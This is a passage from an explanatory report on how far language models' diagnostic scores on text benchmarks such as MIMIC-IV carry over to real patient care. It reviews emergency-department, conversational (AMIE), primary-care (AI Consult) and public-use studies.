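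Easy cases help explain why the scores are so high, though they can't explain an increase on a fixed set of patients. In the unaltered version of Zhang and colleagues' test, GLM-4.5-Air gave highly consistent diagnoses across five runs for about half of the patients, and it diagnosed 98.9% of those patients correctly. The same group also tested models on 990 published case reports, which tend to describe harder and rarer illnesses. Qwen-3.5 scored 72.2% on those, compared with 90.0% on the seven-disease set. The case reports differ from MIMIC-IV in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the scores directly.

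Lenient marking explains little of the rise in scores on MIMIC-CDM, but it affects comparisons between benchmarks. Schwethelm and colleagues give the model the names of all 19 possible diagnoses, which makes a correct answer easier. A language model marked MIRA's answers, and a physician who checked a sample of 200 of its decisions agreed with 96.5% of them. If every disagreement had been undeserved credit, MIRA's score would fall by about 3.5 points. Some of the disagreements were over details, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as pneumonia.

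Exposure in training is the hardest explanation to rule out, but Qwen 3.5 2B's results offer some evidence against memorised notes. A model that small has little room to store thousands of discharge summaries. If it had memorised them, it should also have done better on the new benchmark, whose patients come from the same collection. Its 82.0% on MIMIC-CDM could still come partly from knowing the four diseases.

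Clinician filtering can't have directly caused the rise in scores, because the models of 2024 and 2026 read summaries that doctors had written years earlier. It could still have contributed if newer models are better at recognising textbook descriptions. Part of the improvement would then disappear when patients described the same illnesses in their own words.

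## How far text-only results carry over to the care of patients

The larger models of 2026 get between 82% and 90% of MIMIC-IV cases right, depending on the test. How well such a score predicts a diagnostic assistant's performance with a hospital's own patients depends mostly on the assistant's job. An assistant that rereads charts would work with text much like the benchmark's, but one that talks to patients would have to start before anyone had written anything down.

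### The case for testing on text

Doctors often act on a colleague's written account, so it is reasonable to test a model on one. A hospital's assistant would probably read the record too. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult inside its electronic record. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, AI Consult analyses what the clinician enters, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and flags possible problems with a green, yellow or red alert. It has no access to the conversation, so a test based on recordings of the visit would measure something the tool doesn't do.

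With text, researchers can give doctors and models the same facts, as Hager and colleagues did. In a live visit, doctors and models would collect different facts, so it would be hard to tell whether a better diagnosis came from better evidence or better reasoning.

Tests on old records are also safe, because a wrong answer can't affect care that has already been given. A benchmark can include hundreds of people with a blood clot in the lung, while a small live trial might not include any. When a company releases a new model, researchers can quickly rerun the benchmark, but a live trial has to start again with new patients.

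### The work that comes before the text

By the time a model reads the woman's discharge summary, her doctors have already questioned and examined her, decided that a scan was worthwhile, and decided after the scan that she needed no more tests.

Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess who helped lead two of the main studies of diagnosis by language models, made a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates" and good at collecting information from a patient by conversation. He thought they were poor at the rest, such as examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling other people to find out more.

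The timing of the notes weakens the argument that an assistant would read the same record as the benchmark. While a patient is still in the emergency department, the record contains a triage entry and perhaps half a note. Staff write the discharge summary after the diagnosis is settled, when an assistant can no longer help with it. The argument holds for an assistant that audits finished charts, but one meant to help during the emergency visit needs to be tested on what staff had written by that point.

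Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, tested 21 language models on the whole course of a case and found a large gap in performance between reaching a final diagnosis and reasoning through the early, open-ended part, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026).

### Emergency patients at three points in their stay

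The best-known test on less processed records comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind MIMIC-IV. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used the records of 76 emergency patients there. They gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and two experienced internal medicine physicians, what the staff had recorded at each of three points in a patient's care. Each model and physician listed up to five possible diagnoses.

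The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes what each stage contained. The table combines these descriptions with the scores from *Science*. Each score is the share of patients for whom a reader's list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the stay | What staff had recorded by then | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
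|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, urgency level, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| End of the emergency visit | The doctor's history, examination and reasoning, blood results, imaging reports | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | The admitting doctors' history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

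At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points of comparison. By admission, o1 was right about only two more patients than the better physician.

The two physicians who scored the lists did not know whether a person or a model had written them, and almost always said they couldn't tell. They had earlier read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the correct diagnosis. Before discussion, they gave the same score, from 0 to 5, to only 54% of the lists.

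This design avoids several problems of the MIMIC-IV benchmarks. The triage nurse wrote the note without knowing how the stay would end, so hindsight could not shape it. Brodeur and colleagues chose patients at random from a two-week period rather than by disease. The correct answer came from doctors who had looked at what happened later, not from a billing code.

The scores also give a rough idea of how much the hospital's own work adds. For the same patients, the model's correct diagnoses rose from 51 at triage to 62 at admission, and the two physicians' rose more, by 18 and 15. Part of the rise comes from new evidence such as scans and blood tests, and part from other doctors' interpretation of it, since the admission record includes the admitting team's assessment. Brodeur and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

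At every stage, the text is still what staff chose to write, and even the triage record includes a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency doctor's history may have been written after the scan, because the researchers collected it at the end of the visit. Like the MIMIC-IV sets, the study leaves out patients who went home. It includes only people admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so it would have excluded the woman with appendicitis, who went to surgeons.

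Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that doctors use sounds and images that their study did not include. They add that many benchmarks, including several of their own experiments, use cases that clinicians have carefully cleaned up, so they may overstate how well a model would do with "messy" data. Rodman was more confident about the emergency experiment. He told the radio report *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) that the model works with messy emergency department data, but he doubted it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

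### Objections to the emergency study

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, points out that the study included no emergency physicians. The model did better than the internal medicine physicians at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle, and about as well at admission, which is internal medicine's work. She also argues that emergency doctors aren't trying to guess the final diagnosis. For chest pain, they list a heart attack before heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely, because missing a heart attack can kill the patient. A list ordered that way would score badly in this study.

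Panthagani would prefer to count how often a reader misses a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues came closest to this in a separate experiment on only 18 teaching cases. From the triage information, o1-preview named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than doctors or GPT-4 named.

In a letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the study's marking rewards long lists. The objection is strong for the management cases, where one question offered points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. It applies less to the emergency patients, because each list had at most five diagnoses. allenlimd also writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 67.1% of triage cases, but that figure counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in the five. MIMIC-CDM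 accepts only one diagnosis, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. He asked whether the errors were mainly among elderly people, non-English speakers or those with unusual symptoms. The study had 76 patients, too few to answer that question.

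These objections are about whether o1's results on charts carry over to work in an emergency department, not about how well it read the charts. As Panthagani notes, the staff had already interviewed and examined the patients and ordered the tests.

### Real patients before an appointment

AMIE is one of the few conversational systems that researchers have tried with real patients describing their problems in their own words. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic exchanged typed messages with it up to five days before the visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Brodeur is the same researcher cited earlier, here with a different team that included Google.

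AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk or upset, but no physician needed to. The clinic received the transcript and a summary before the visit, although in 16 of 60 survey replies the clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read them.

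Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each chart and settled on a final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

The difference between that 56% and the scores in the 80s and 90s on MIMIC-IV tests can't be attributed to clinician filtering, because AMIE had no examination, blood results or scans, and its answers weren't limited to a few diseases. But the study does show that a model can come close to the diagnosis in most cases by questioning real people, without a doctor's history to start from.

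The accuracy figures have a weakness similar to the incorporation bias in MIMIC-IV. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first. AMIE was slightly more accurate for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

Independent physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses similar in quality and the plans similar in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The clinicians could examine the patient, open the chart and read AMIE's transcript. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues think that AMIE considered a wider range of diagnoses because it had less information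 than the clinicians, and so proposed more tests.

The patients differed from typical emergency department patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Each had a single complaint, was recorded by the clinic as speaking English as a first language, and had a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Participants were younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients and accounted for only 98 of the 1,452 visits in the period.

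Two people had to leave the study because of those exclusions. In both cases the reason for the visit in the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss, which was a pregnancy-related matter for one and mental health for the other. The study didn't check for such mismatches and would have missed others, so two among the 114 who began a conversation is probably an undercount. A benchmark that begins with the recorded complaint can't include this problem.

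The next AMIE paper, published in *Nature* in June 2026, returned to using patient actors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Xing noted that the paper did not address the earlier finding that doctors' plans were more practical and cheaper.

### Assistants that read what the clinician types

Penda Health's AI Consult was tested in a much larger trial, whose design is closer to that of a text benchmark because the model receives only the clinician's entries. Most of the company's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

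The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because clinicians with and without the tool saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. With or without the adjustment, the trial didn't show a benefit to patients.

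The written records did improve. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the clinician had the tool. The results were similar for the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

Judged from the notes alone, AI Consult would have appeared to improve care. Perhaps it did, and the trial was too small to show it, since few primary care patients do badly within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Or the tool may mainly have helped clinicians write notes that satisfy an expert. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

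The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe in 91.8% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, but the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

Before the trial, Penda had used decision trees for common conditions and then an early language model tool, and it audited 100 randomly chosen cases from that tool before building the next version, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A hospital that buys an assistant based on a benchmark score would skip this stage.

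Clinicians can also use a system less over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a first-stage trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. The system fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks, according to *Nature Medicine*'s summary.

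### Members of the public

A study from Oxford found a sharp contrast between reading a case and dealing with a person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

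When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The facts and the models were the same, so the loss came from the exchange between people and the models. The University of Oxford lists three causes. People often didn't know what information to give, the models answered differently after small changes in the question, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. The woman with abdominal pain would probably have had the first problem, because she thought the fish was important and had no reason to think the movement of the pain was.

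Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This finding matters for MIMIC-IV tests that use a patient agent, such as MIRA's, because a real person may leave things out or stop reading.

The Oxford participants were not ill, and people with real pain might try harder or describe it better. The models they used date from 2024. AMIE's results are much better, and one reason may be that its developers set it up to lead the conversation, ask follow-up questions and read its summary back to the patient for correction. The Oxford participants had to lead the conversation themselves. The two studies also differ in their patients, models and scoring, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how the conversations were run.

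### What a MIMIC-IV score can support

**Ranking models on the same text** is the best-supported use of a MIMIC-IV score, because every model is tested on the same cases and scored against the same reference diagnoses, with the same errors. As explained earlier, differences of a few points mean little, but a gap of 20 points on 2,400 patients is a real difference in how well the models read clinical notes. Given the Oxford results, the ranking may not hold for conversations with patients.

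The next use is **a second reading of a finished chart**. An auditor looking for discharge summaries that don't fit the laboratory results would give a model nearly the same task as MIMIC-CDM. The evidence is strongest for the few diseases in that benchmark and for notes written in the style of one Boston hospital. The false-alarm rate also matters, since a model that wrongly flagged one in five healthy patients would soon annoy the staff. The evidence doesn't include that rate, because nearly all the benchmark patients have one of the listed diseases.

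A language model can be valuable as a second reader of a patient's chart. Michigan Public describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse, leading the doctors to suspect that their drug wasn't working. The model noticed in the chart a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly linked it to the decline. Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use of the technology is to spot when doctors may be heading in the wrong direction. That requires reading charts that are still incomplete, a skill that MIMIC-IV discharge summaries can't test.

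Doctors who use a model don't automatically match its score either. On six older diagnostic cases whose results Brodeur and colleagues reuse, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a randomized trial found that Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, made doctors faster at diagnosing rheumatic disease but no more accurate.

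The score only weakly supports using a model to **order tests**. In the information-gathering setting, researchers can see whether a model requests the tests that guidelines recommend and that the hospital did, but not the results or costs of tests the hospital didn't do. The AMIE study, which involved real patients, found its model weakest on the cost and practicality of its plans.

MIMIC-CDM provides almost no evidence that a model can take a history, because the model receives a written history at the start. Tests with a patient agent show whether a model asks the standard questions. Studies with people are better evidence, but their results are mixed, with AMIE doing well among selected patients and ordinary chatbots failing with the public.

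Text-only results do not support letting a model act alone. Even the studies with live patients kept a person in charge. A physician watched each AMIE conversation, and Penda's clinicians decided what to do with every alert. If a model acted alone, nobody could reject the 4.2% of reviewed advice that the experts thought unsafe or inappropriate. However, the same review found most of the clinicians' choices unjustified, so a human check is not always reliable.

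### Tests that start closer to the patient

The easiest improvement is to use snapshots of the chart at decision points, which the emergency study at Beth Israel Deaconess shows a hospital can produce. The next version of that study could include patients who went home and compare the model with emergency physicians. It could also use the time at which staff saved each note, so that a history typed after the scan isn't mistaken for one typed before it. MIMIC-IV's public release has neither the triage nurse's note nor the admission note, and Brodeur and colleagues say that privacy rules prevent them from sharing theirs. If the hospital de-identified such notes and added them to the database, other researchers could repeat the test.

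Researchers could measure clinician filtering directly by giving a model the transcript of a visit, then the doctor's note of the same visit, and comparing the two diagnoses. The Australian team that filmed surgical ward rounds and the American teams that recorded clinic visits already had both kinds of material, though they were studying the notes and not testing models. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues have transcripts and charts for 98 patients, but many of the clinicians had read the transcript. Preparing those transcripts was also laborious, because staff removed identifying details from each one by hand and a second person checked it before it went to Google.

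Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note, may soon provide more material of this kind, and Brodeur and colleagues point to them as a possible basis for such studies. The recordings would keep the patient's wording and hesitations, but not how tense an abdomen felt unless the doctor said it aloud.

Testing a model on images requires the original scans, as in the Johannesburg study. The closest attempt to test the physical examination uses a version of AMIE that works by live video. Google reports that it interprets what it sees and hears and guides the patient through a virtual examination, and that evaluators rated it favourably in a randomized study with actors. Because an actor pretending to have a sore abdomen doesn't have an inflamed appendix, the study tests the system's conversation and instructions more than its ability to detect physical signs.

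In silent running, a model reads the records of patients as they arrive, and clinicians don't see its answers. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so the model can't have learned them in training. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told Science Media Centre that only a prospective study can settle the concern that a model has already seen the answers. Silent running includes every patient who arrives, and its risk is limited mainly to privacy. Part of the AMIE study worked this way. The system wrote a management plan for each patient that neither the patient nor the clinician saw. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* similarly compared the model with doctors on 32 consecutive adults in early 2024 while the clinical team gave its usual care.

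In silent running, as in a replayed record, a scan that the model recommends but the doctors don't order is never done. Only a trial in which clinicians can act on the advice shows what happens next, and the Kenyan results show that such a trial needs many patients to detect an effect on health. Google and the American provider Included Health have announced a nationwide randomized trial comparing conversational AI with standard practice (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Its patients will be seeking care online, so the trial won't include hands-on exams such as pressing on the abdomen.
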